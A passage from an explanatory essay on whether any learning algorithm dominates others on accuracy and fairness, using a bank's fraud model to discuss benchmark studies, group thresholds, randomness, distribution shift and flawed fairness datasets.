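Kenfack and colleagues conclude that the two foundation models are the most accurate learners and also the least fair, while the older learners are less accurate and about as unfair. Their results support the claim about the older learners better than the claim about the foundation models. TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5 had the largest demographic parity gaps on the census tasks, but XGBoost was close behind. The random forest had the largest equalized odds gap on those tasks, and logistic regression had the largest on the other tasks. Kenfack, Ebrahimi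 Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, had already warned that models of this kind can amplify bias when accuracy is the goal. That is a good reason to check them, but in this comparison they were hardly less fair than the alternatives.

The table also contains apparent reversals. Logistic regression had the smallest equalized odds gap on the census tasks and the largest on the others, and it swapped places with XGBoost on both measures. But the differences are small compared with the standard deviations, and the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides bias, so this is weak evidence for the reversal claim.

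The older learners ran with default settings. Tuning might have narrowed the gap in accuracy, and it can also change fairness a lot, as Perrone and colleagues found for forests. None of the models used the protected attribute when making predictions, so the results may not carry over to a bank that uses that attribute. The results are also averaged over tasks, so TabICLv2 may not have won on every one. They make TabICLv2 a reasonable first choice for similar data, but they don't show that it dominates the other algorithms.

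Which learners are on the Pareto front also depends on which other learners are compared. The same paper introduces FairTFM, a foundation model trained so that its internal description of a person reveals little about the person's group. On the census tasks, one version reached an accuracy of 0.729 and an equalized odds gap of 0.098, making it slightly more accurate and clearly fairer than logistic regression. Logistic regression was therefore on the front only because the other candidates were trained without regard to fairness.

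### Tree ensembles and the worst-off group

A few years earlier, forests and boosted trees were the strongest candidates for a dominant algorithm. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 model configurations from 17 model classes on eight datasets. They divided the people in each dataset into four groups, for example by combining race and sex, and measured each model's accuracy in the group where it did worst.

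The tree ensembles were trained without a fairness objective. The comparison included three fairness corrections, applied to boosted trees, and several methods that train neural networks to do well on the hardest cases or groups. The tree ensembles matched or beat these methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. Other methods reached a higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant. Trees also took much less computing time to tune. On the largest dataset, 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of one of the neural methods took 58 days of GPU time.

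Gardner and colleagues don't know why the trees did so well, but suspect it was because of their strong overall performance. Across the settings of a given algorithm, overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87. They also caution that all the robust methods used the same kind of neural network, so a better network might have changed the result.

But worst-group accuracy is as poor a guide for the bank as overall accuracy. In the example with 10,000 applicants in each age group, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 91.5%, while accepting everybody would score 98.5%. Trees could have the highest worst-group accuracy and still have very unequal false positive rates. The study also compared families of learners on eight datasets without adding bias, so it can't show that any one tree learner keeps its lead when the bias changes.

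Later results partly agree. In TableShift, members of the same team tested models on populations that differed from the training data, and none consistently beat boosted trees. But on Kenfack and colleagues' 120 census tasks, the foundation models were about 2.6 percentage points more accurate than XGBoost and the random forest. Kenfack and colleagues didn't report worst-group accuracy, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier finding, but tree ensembles can no longer be assumed to have the highest overall accuracy on tables of this size.

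### The case for comparing whole curves

A deeper objection is that the comparisons so far have looked at the wrong thing. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, provide the material for an argument with three premises:

1. By setting a different threshold for each group, a developer can turn one learner's score into many classifiers, from the most accurate one to one with equal error rates.
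2. The gap between groups at a single threshold therefore depends on the threshold as well as the learner, so developers should compare the whole curves of accuracy against fairness.
3. The most accurate score has the best curve at every level of fairness.

If all three are true, a bank should pick the most accurate learner and then use thresholds to make it as fair as required. It wouldn't matter which learner was fairer at a common threshold.

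In the first section, learner P caught 58% of fraud with an FPR ratio of 0.40, and learner Q caught 52% with a ratio of 0.75, so neither dominated the other. If group thresholds could raise P's ratio to 0.75 while lowering its catch rate by 3 percentage points, P would catch 55% of fraud with the same ratio as Q, so it would dominate Q.

Cruz and Hardt tested the third premise on five census tasks of 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, using four racial groups. They trained 1,000 models per task, using boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and combined with fairness corrections. To make the models comparable, they first "unprocessed" each one by choosing each group's threshold for accuracy alone, even if the model had been trained to be fair. This let them measure how accurate the underlying score was. They then took the score with the highest unprocessed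 accuracy, adjusted its thresholds to meet increasingly strict limits on the equalized odds gap, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

On every task, this one score matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The same was true on a smaller health survey. In pairwise comparisons on the income task, the model with the higher unprocessed accuracy also stayed ahead at every level of fairness.

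On the census tasks, the winning score always came from boosted trees. On three of the five tasks, the winning model was trained with a fairness correction, so fairness-blind training isn't always best. The quality of the score mattered, not how the developer obtained it. The results may also explain some of the instability that FairGround found among corrections, because methods that reach different levels of fairness are hard to rank.

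### When the curves cross

The third premise has a theoretical basis, but it isn't always true. Cruz and Hardt cite a theorem that if a score is close in squared error to the best possible one, then adjusting its thresholds gives a nearly optimal classifier among those with equal error rates. They also cite counterexamples, but found none among their 11,000 models.

An invented case shows what can go wrong. Learners J and K each refuse 5% of honest applicants in both groups, and the groups contain equal numbers of fraudsters:

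| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, group A | 40% | 50% |
| TPR, group B | 80% | 60% |
| Overall TPR with equal FPRs | 60% | 55% |
| Overall TPR with equal FPRs and equal TPRs | 40% | 50% |

J ranks above K if the bank requires only equal false positive rates. If the bank also requires equal true positive rates, it has to lower the true positive rate in group B to match group A's, for instance by making some decisions in group B at random. K then ranks above J, because it catches 50% of fraud and J catches only 40%.

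Neither score is close to the best possible, because J is worse in group A and K is worse in group B. A bank that used K's score for group A and J's for group B would catch 65% of fraud under the first requirement and 50% under the second, which is at least as good as either learner alone. The most accurate score is therefore a safe choice if it is close to the best possible in each group, but a high average isn't enough. A separability disparity makes this problem more likely, since a learner can then get a high average mostly from the group whose features are more informative.

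### What group thresholds require

The first premise requires the bank to know each applicant's group when it decides. A bank knows its applicants' ages, but many organisations don't record race or disability. Without the protected attribute, an organisation can use only one threshold, and the gap a learner produces at that threshold matters again. Pombal and colleagues compared learners at a single threshold in the fraud experiment. They didn't measure how much fraud the random forests would have caught with group thresholds that equalised the false positive rates, so we can't tell whether the reversal would have mattered to a bank that could use such thresholds.

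Using the attribute this way may also be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The rules for other attributes and for banking vary between countries. Even where group thresholds are legal, some people object to treating two applicants with the same score differently. Cruz and Hardt discuss only how best to equalise error rates, and take no position on whether they should be equal.

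The bank also needs reliable labels to find the most accurate score and then to set the thresholds. Label bias can mislead it at both steps, and group thresholds failed when the bank counted its own refusals as fraud.

The amount of data needed depends on the fairness criterion. Suppose the records used to set thresholds include 5,000 applicants from the smaller group, of whom 50 are fraudsters. An FPR of 5%, calculated from the 4,950 honest applicants, has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A TPR of 50%, calculated from the 50 fraudsters, has a standard error of about 7 points. The bank could therefore equalise false positive rates fairly well, but could hardly equalise true positive rates. Cruz and Hardt's census tasks were large enough to avoid this problem. Their results were much less certain on the health survey, which had about 49,000 people, and they suggest that the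 best score on a smaller dataset may also be further from the best possible score.

If all these requirements are met, the argument is strong, and it removes one common reason for saying that there is no winner, which is having to choose between an accurate learner and a fair one. But it doesn't rule out rankings that reverse when the bias changes. Cruz and Hardt added no bias to their data, and on the census tasks they trained and tested on random parts of the same survey. Their results show that the most accurate score on a dataset can also be the best starting point for fairness there. Under a different bias, another learner may produce the most accurate score, just as XGBoost fell from third place to last when features went missing.

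### Choosing when no learner dominates

Suppose a bank doesn't know which of three bias conditions its future data will have. It tests three learners under all of them, keeps only classifiers that meet its fairness requirement, and records the percentage of fraud that each catches. The numbers are invented:

| Learner | Prevalence disparity | Separability disparity | Label bias | Average | Largest regret |
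|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 62 | 60 | 40 | 54 | 15 |
| G | 52 | 53 | 51 | 52 | 10 |
| H | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 15 |

No learner dominates another across the three conditions. F has the highest average, so a bank that chooses by average would pick F.

Regret is how far a learner falls short of the best one in the same condition. Under label bias, H catches 55% of fraud and F catches 40%, so F has a regret of 15 points. F is the best learner in the other two conditions, so its regret there is zero. G's regrets are 10, 7 and 4 points. A bank that wants to minimize its largest possible regret therefore picks G, even though G isn't the best in any condition.

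The average treats the three conditions as equally likely. If the bank thinks label bias has probability q and the other two conditions are equally likely, F is expected to catch 61 − 21q percent of fraud and G 52.5 − 1.5q percent. F is expected to catch the most fraud when q is below about 44%, G when q is between about 44% and 56%, and H when q is above about 56%. A bank that has reinvestigated some of its old cases might be able to tell which range q is in, even without a precise estimate.

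Choosing by largest regret doesn't require probabilities, but it has the defect that testing a learner the bank would never use can change which of the others it picks. Suppose the bank also tests a learner M, which catches 70% of fraud under the prevalence disparity and only 30% in each of the other conditions. M's largest regret is 30 points, so the bank wouldn't choose it. But M raises the best result under the prevalence disparity, which increases G's largest regret to 18 points and leaves F's at 15, so the bank would switch from G to F. Adding M doesn't change the averages of the other three learners, so a bank that goes by the average would still pick F.

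## Why a comparison on one dataset may not hold on another

A bank that chooses a learning algorithm based on test results assumes that the algorithms would rank in the same order on its future applicants. But the ranking may be due to chance in one test, or it may be real but specific to the population, the measure or the way the developers prepared the data.

### Chance errors in a small group

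Suppose a bank tests a classifier on 125,000 applications, roughly two months of records in the fraud experiment, and one group makes up 1% of them. That is 1,250 people, of whom about 12 are fraudsters. At an FPR of 5%, the classifier wrongly refuses about 62 of the 1,238 honest ones. Even if it treats the groups identically, this number varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

√(1,238 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7.7

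The other group is so large that its FPR hardly varies. The FPR ratio passes the 80% rule if the classifier refuses between 50 and 77 honest people in the small group, so a perfectly fair classifier fails in about 7% of samples. The fraud experiment used ten samples, and over that many, a perfectly fair classifier is slightly more likely than not to fail at least once.

The FNR measured on 12 frauds is almost uninformative. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate can easily be anything from 25% to 75%, and a fair classifier fails the 80% rule about 39% of the time. If the group made up 10% of applicants instead of 1%, a fair classifier would almost never fail the rule on the FPR and would fail it on the FNR in about 2% of samples.

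Chance can also make one of two equally fair learners look fairer. If each wrongly refuses about 62 people in the small group, and half of those people are the same for both learners, the difference between their counts has a standard error of about 8. One learner will therefore typically look fairer by 0.1 on the FPR ratio.

Small public datasets have too few people in every group to compare fairness reliably. Narla used school results for 395 students in mathematics and 649 in Portuguese, and found materially different fairness patterns in the two subjects. With so few students, chance alone could produce such a difference.

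### Random seeds, data order and splits

Training also adds randomness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network 50 times per setting on two census tasks and a set of face photographs, always with the same training and test cases. Overall performance changed little from run to run. The fairness gap, which averaged the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate, varied much more, even with corrections such as reweighing.

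A network goes through the training rows in a new random order on each pass, or epoch. When the researchers fixed this order and changed only the starting weights, the fairness gaps in different runs rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94 on the income task. When they fixed the starting weights and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. The rows the network had seen most recently largely determined how fair it was.

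The network's predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the rarest combination of sex and label in the income data. The share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other combination. The TPR for women depends entirely on these predictions, so the fairness gap changed when they did.

A network's place in a fairness ranking can therefore depend on the epoch at which training stopped. Developers could also manipulate that place. One extra epoch whose final examples included equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women made the network about as fair as established corrections did, while a ratio of one to three made it less fair than before. The gaps across the later epochs of one run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps across 200 runs, so a developer can measure the variation by testing one network after each of its later epochs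 instead of training many.

Ganesh and colleagues studied only neural networks. Ordinary logistic regression with a weight penalty has a single best set of weights, so repeated training on the same rows should give the same classifier. A large random forest averages out much of its randomness. A single training run is therefore probably weaker evidence about a neural network than about logistic regression or a large random forest.

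Corrections can have random seeds too. Narla fixed the seed of every classifier, but runs that should have been identical still gave different results. The software for group-specific thresholds made some decisions at random, using a separate seed that the code had left unset.

Results also vary with how the data is split into training and test sets. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) varied the split and found that methods designed to be fair tended to be sensitive to it. They concluded that such methods might be more brittle than researchers had thought.

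### Similar datasets with different causes

New splits of a dataset show how much results vary between samples of the same records, but not how results would change if the records had come about in a slightly different way. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested the effect of such changes on six datasets, including census income, COMPAS and heart disease. For each dataset, they used algorithms to infer a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The data often don't determine which way an arrow points. In the census data, for example, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way.

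The team generated artificial datasets from the alternative graphs and searched for pairs of similar datasets on which the same fairness practice had conflicting effects. Group-specific thresholds had consistent effects in only 5 of 15 combinations of learner and dataset, and calibrated equalized odds, another correction applied after training, in 2 of 15. With logistic regression, group-specific thresholds widened the TPR gap by 0.27 on one version of the census data and narrowed it by 0.10 on another.

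The practices looked much more reliable on the original data alone. Keeping only the top tenth of the features changed the TPR gap on the census data by 0.02, but in the generated versions the change ranged from −0.44 to +0.29. An experimenter who only re-splits one dataset could therefore mistake an unreliable practice for a reliable one.

The counts describe worst cases, because they come from a search for contradictions among a thousand variants of each graph. The data were also generated on the assumptions that effects are linear and that no hidden variable influences two others. The study tested fairness practices, so it doesn't show how often the ranking of the learning algorithms themselves would change.

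### Another state, another ranking

The effects of fairness corrections also vary between real populations. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) created prediction tasks from census surveys of all fifty American states and Puerto Rico. They trained boosted trees in each state to predict who earned more than $50,000 and applied three corrections aimed at demographic parity. Learned fair representations reduced the gap between groups by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Group thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

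Moving a model to another state could unpredictably improve or worsen its accuracy and its fairness, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it in another. Time had less effect. Models trained on data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018 became slightly less accurate, but their demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. A bank's fraud model may be less stable over time, because fraudsters, unlike census respondents, change their behaviour to defeat a classifier.

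On the national data, group thresholds did better than learned fair representations on both accuracy and fairness. Group thresholds had an accuracy of 79.2% and a gap of 0.3 percentage points between white and Black people, while learned fair representations had an accuracy of 78.7% and a gap of 16.6 points. Yet learned fair representations tended to rank well in Simson and colleagues' collection, although rankings there were unstable across scenarios.

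In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a benchmark called WhyShift to examine whether rankings hold under different kinds of change. In an X-shift, the mix of people changes, but people with the same features remain as likely to have a positive label. In a Y|X-shift, that likelihood changes. Label bias confined to the training data is a Y|X-shift, because the same features then go with different labels in training and afterwards.

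The team compared 22 methods, including logistic regression, neural networks, forests, boosted trees and fairness corrections, with 200 hyperparameter settings each. The table covers seven shifts. The accuracy drop is for the best XGBoost model, and R² measures how well a model's accuracy on the old population predicts its accuracy on the new one, where 1 is perfect:

| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share of drop due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
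|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
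| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Results on the original data predicted results on the new data fairly well in the last two rows, where X-shifts caused most of the loss in performance, but poorly in the other five. The ranking of the methods changed considerably between shifts, and it also varied between target populations when the task and the training population stayed the same.

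These R² values are better evidence about rankings than the correlation of 0.81 that Gardner and colleagues found in TableShift, because each comes from a single task. However, R² covers every hyperparameter setting, including bad ones that no bank would use, and only two of the seven shifts were mainly X-shifts. The accident data had the lowest R² even though its Y|X share was just 60%, so the kind of shift doesn't fully explain the differences in R². The ranking is also by performance rather than fairness.

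Part of the ranking was stable. Forests and boosted trees were competitive in six of the seven settings, although they lost about as much accuracy as the other methods. The fairness corrections, which used XGBoost as their base learner, predicted no better than plain XGBoost.

Y|X-shifts seem to be common in tables of this kind. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and they attribute most of the fall to Y|X-shifts in at least 80% of them. They suspect that missing features are often the reason. When they added English proficiency to the income data, XGBoost's drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to about 2. Adding it made no significant difference to the drop between California and South Dakota.

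*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 geographic shifts on three of the census tasks. Its evaluation assumes, rather than shows, that it is unrealistic to expect one method to be best across so many shifts.

### Measures, thresholds and definitions of the label

A ranking can change even if the learners and the applicants stay the same. Take two learners whose scores for honest applicants follow bell curves, at a bank with equally large age groups. The "shifted" learner's scores for older people are a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. The "spread" learner gives both groups the same average, but its scores for older people are 13% more spread out:

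| Learner | FPR ratio at an overall FPR of 5% | FPR ratio at an overall FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The spread learner is fairer when the ceiling on false positives is 5%, and the shifted learner is fairer when it is 1%. A comparison at a loose ceiling could therefore mislead a bank that uses a stricter one. The choice between ratios and differences also matters. As the ceiling tightens, the ratio of the shifted learner's two FPRs gets worse, but the difference between them shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.6.

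Friedler and colleagues found that different algorithms tended to do well on different definitions of fairness, but that many of the measures were strongly correlated. If a learner does best on five correlated measures, those results are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence that it is fairer than the others.

The definition of a positive label is often arbitrary. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the original survey behind Adult, the census income dataset, and varied the income threshold for a positive label, originally $50,000, from $6,000 to about $70,000. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. When the exponentiated gradient method was aimed at demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates between groups grew steadily as the threshold rose.

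Ding and colleagues chose the settings for learned fair representations at the $50,000 limit and kept them for all the other limits, so some of the method's apparent dependence on the limit may come from tuning.

### Preparation of the data and tuning

Developers have to clean a table before a learner can use it, and the cleaning can change the bias. Simson and colleagues' software lets users drop a column with missing values, drop the affected rows or fill the gaps. Suppose a bank has 10,000 older applicants, 150 of them fraudsters, and 30% of the honest ones leave the employer field blank because they are retired. If the fraudsters always fill it in, dropping incomplete rows raises the group's fraud rate from 1.5% to 2.1%, while filling the gaps leaves it unchanged. Two teams with the same records could therefore compare learners under different prevalence disparities without realising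 it.

*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that build fairness into training, warns that small variations in how data is prepared and split can significantly affect performance. It attributes some of the disagreement in earlier research to these inconsistencies and proposes a standard procedure. A standard procedure makes comparisons easier to reproduce, but if every study fills in missing values the same way, the studies can't show whether the ranking depends on that choice.

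The way a dataset is prepared can also favour one learner. For the Bank Account Fraud suite, Jesus and colleagues started with the features that mattered most to their five best LightGBM models, then cut the list to thirty by hand. They checked how far the list overlapped with the features that forests, single trees and logistic regression relied on. Still, a feature that helps only logistic regression was less likely to be included, so a win for LightGBM on this suite should be treated with some caution.

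One learner can appear better than another just because it was tuned more. For example, two equally good learners might have true positive rates that vary between hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a developer tries 50 settings of one and 5 of the other and keeps the best of each, the first will lead by about 2.2 points on average. If the settings differ only because of noise in the test data, the lead will disappear on new applicants. If some settings are really better than others, the lead will persist, but further tuning of the second learner would remove it.

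Giving every method the same number of trials isn't entirely fair either. Liu and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method, but the robust training methods had all the settings of a neural network plus their own, so 200 trials covered their options less thoroughly. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) expanded the study to 45 methods and found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of base learner and the tuning affected performance more than the settings that define how robust a method is meant to be.

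### Faults of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Fairness researchers rely heavily on three datasets, all with serious faults. One of them, Adult, had appeared in more than three hundred fairness papers by 2021. Its records come from a 1994 survey. Jesus and colleagues note that the sampling depends on a poorly documented variable and that the prediction task does not match any real census task.

Adult's most damaging fault for comparing learners is its $50,000 income threshold. This was the 76th percentile of income in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A classifier that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right for about 89% of women. Ding and colleagues found that logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, so a learner that looks fair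 by accuracy on Adult may not look fair on other datasets.

In COMPAS, the label is biased as well as the features. Risk assessment datasets of this kind record rearrests, which depend on policing just as earlier arrests do. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) add in *It's COMPASlicated* that officials often record a defendant's race by observation instead of asking. Jesus and colleagues list further problems, including missing values and features that reveal the label. Judges and other officials also influence what happens to a defendant, so equal error rates in a model's predictions don't guarantee equal treatment in court.

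The German Credit dataset describes people who applied for loans between 1973 and 1975. It has a column called "personal status and sex", but the categories overlap, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from it. A later corrected release confirms this. Any ranking of learners on this dataset by their fairness to men and women is therefore meaningless, even if researchers repeated the experiment carefully.

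The standard datasets may also be a weak test of how learners cope when the features predict the label differently in different groups. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest demographic group in each of five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and tested it on the smallest. It did almost as well as a model trained for the smallest group, which suggests that the features predict the label in much the same way in both groups.

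### What a transferable comparison would report

Researchers who compare algorithms to guide other organisations should first describe their data. They should report each group's size and share of positive labels, how well the features separate positives from negatives within each group, and how well the features predict group membership. They should also explain who assigned the labels and whose outcomes are missing. Readers can then judge whether the biases resemble those in their own data, although estimating the label errors will involve some guesswork.

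Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a similar information sheet for fairness corrections. The sheet states which definition of fairness a method targets, which learners it works with and where its developers have tested it. They argue that no general leaderboard of corrections can exist, because the appropriate definition of fairness depends so much on the setting.

The experimenters should then repeat the whole procedure with new splits, seeds and data orders, and give every learner the same tuning budget. They should choose settings using data separate from the test set. Results from repeated splits will look more consistent than results from new applicants would, because two random training sets that each contain 70% of the records share about 70% of their rows.

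They should also report an interval for the difference between two learners instead of a separate interval for each. Suppose both learners wrongly refuse the same 31 people in the group of 1,250, and one wrongly refuses 40 others while the other wrongly refuses 22 others. Their totals are 71 and 53, and the 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 55 to 87 and 39 to 67. But the 31 shared errors cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The difference is 18, with a standard error of √(40 + 22) ≈ 7.9 and an interval of about 3 to 33, so the learner with fewer errors is probably fairer to this group.

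Experimenters should report results for several thresholds and measures, including both ratios and differences. But more comparisons also produce more spurious differences. Six learners form 15 pairs, and if all six are equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% significance level produces 0.75 spurious differences on average. Ten combinations of threshold and measure would raise that to 7.5. Experimenters should therefore name their main measure and threshold in advance and treat surprising results on the others as findings that need checking.

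Finally, they should test the learners under injected bias, which a bank can do with its own records, as Pombal and colleagues did. It might discard honest applications from one group to raise that group's fraud rate, add noise to the group's most informative features, or flip some of its training labels but not its test labels. The bank should test each bias at several strengths and compare the results with those from the unaltered data. The most useful result is the strength at which two learners swap ranks. If the top learner stays first until 30% of one group's labels are wrong, and the bank has reinvestigated a sample of cases and found 5% wrong, it can be fairly confident in the ranking.

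Such a test can't show which bias the bank's data already has. The flips add to any errors in the original labels, so data described as "10% wrong" might really be 25% wrong. If the existing errors also affect the test labels, the wrong learner may rank first even on the unaltered data.

The results also hold only for the forms of bias that the experimenters tested. Randomly flipping labels doesn't reproduce the errors that a previous classifier's refusals leave in the records, and experimenters can't simulate fraud techniques that don't exist yet. Even if a learner keeps its lead in every stress test on one bank's applicants, another bank would have to repeat the tests on its own records.
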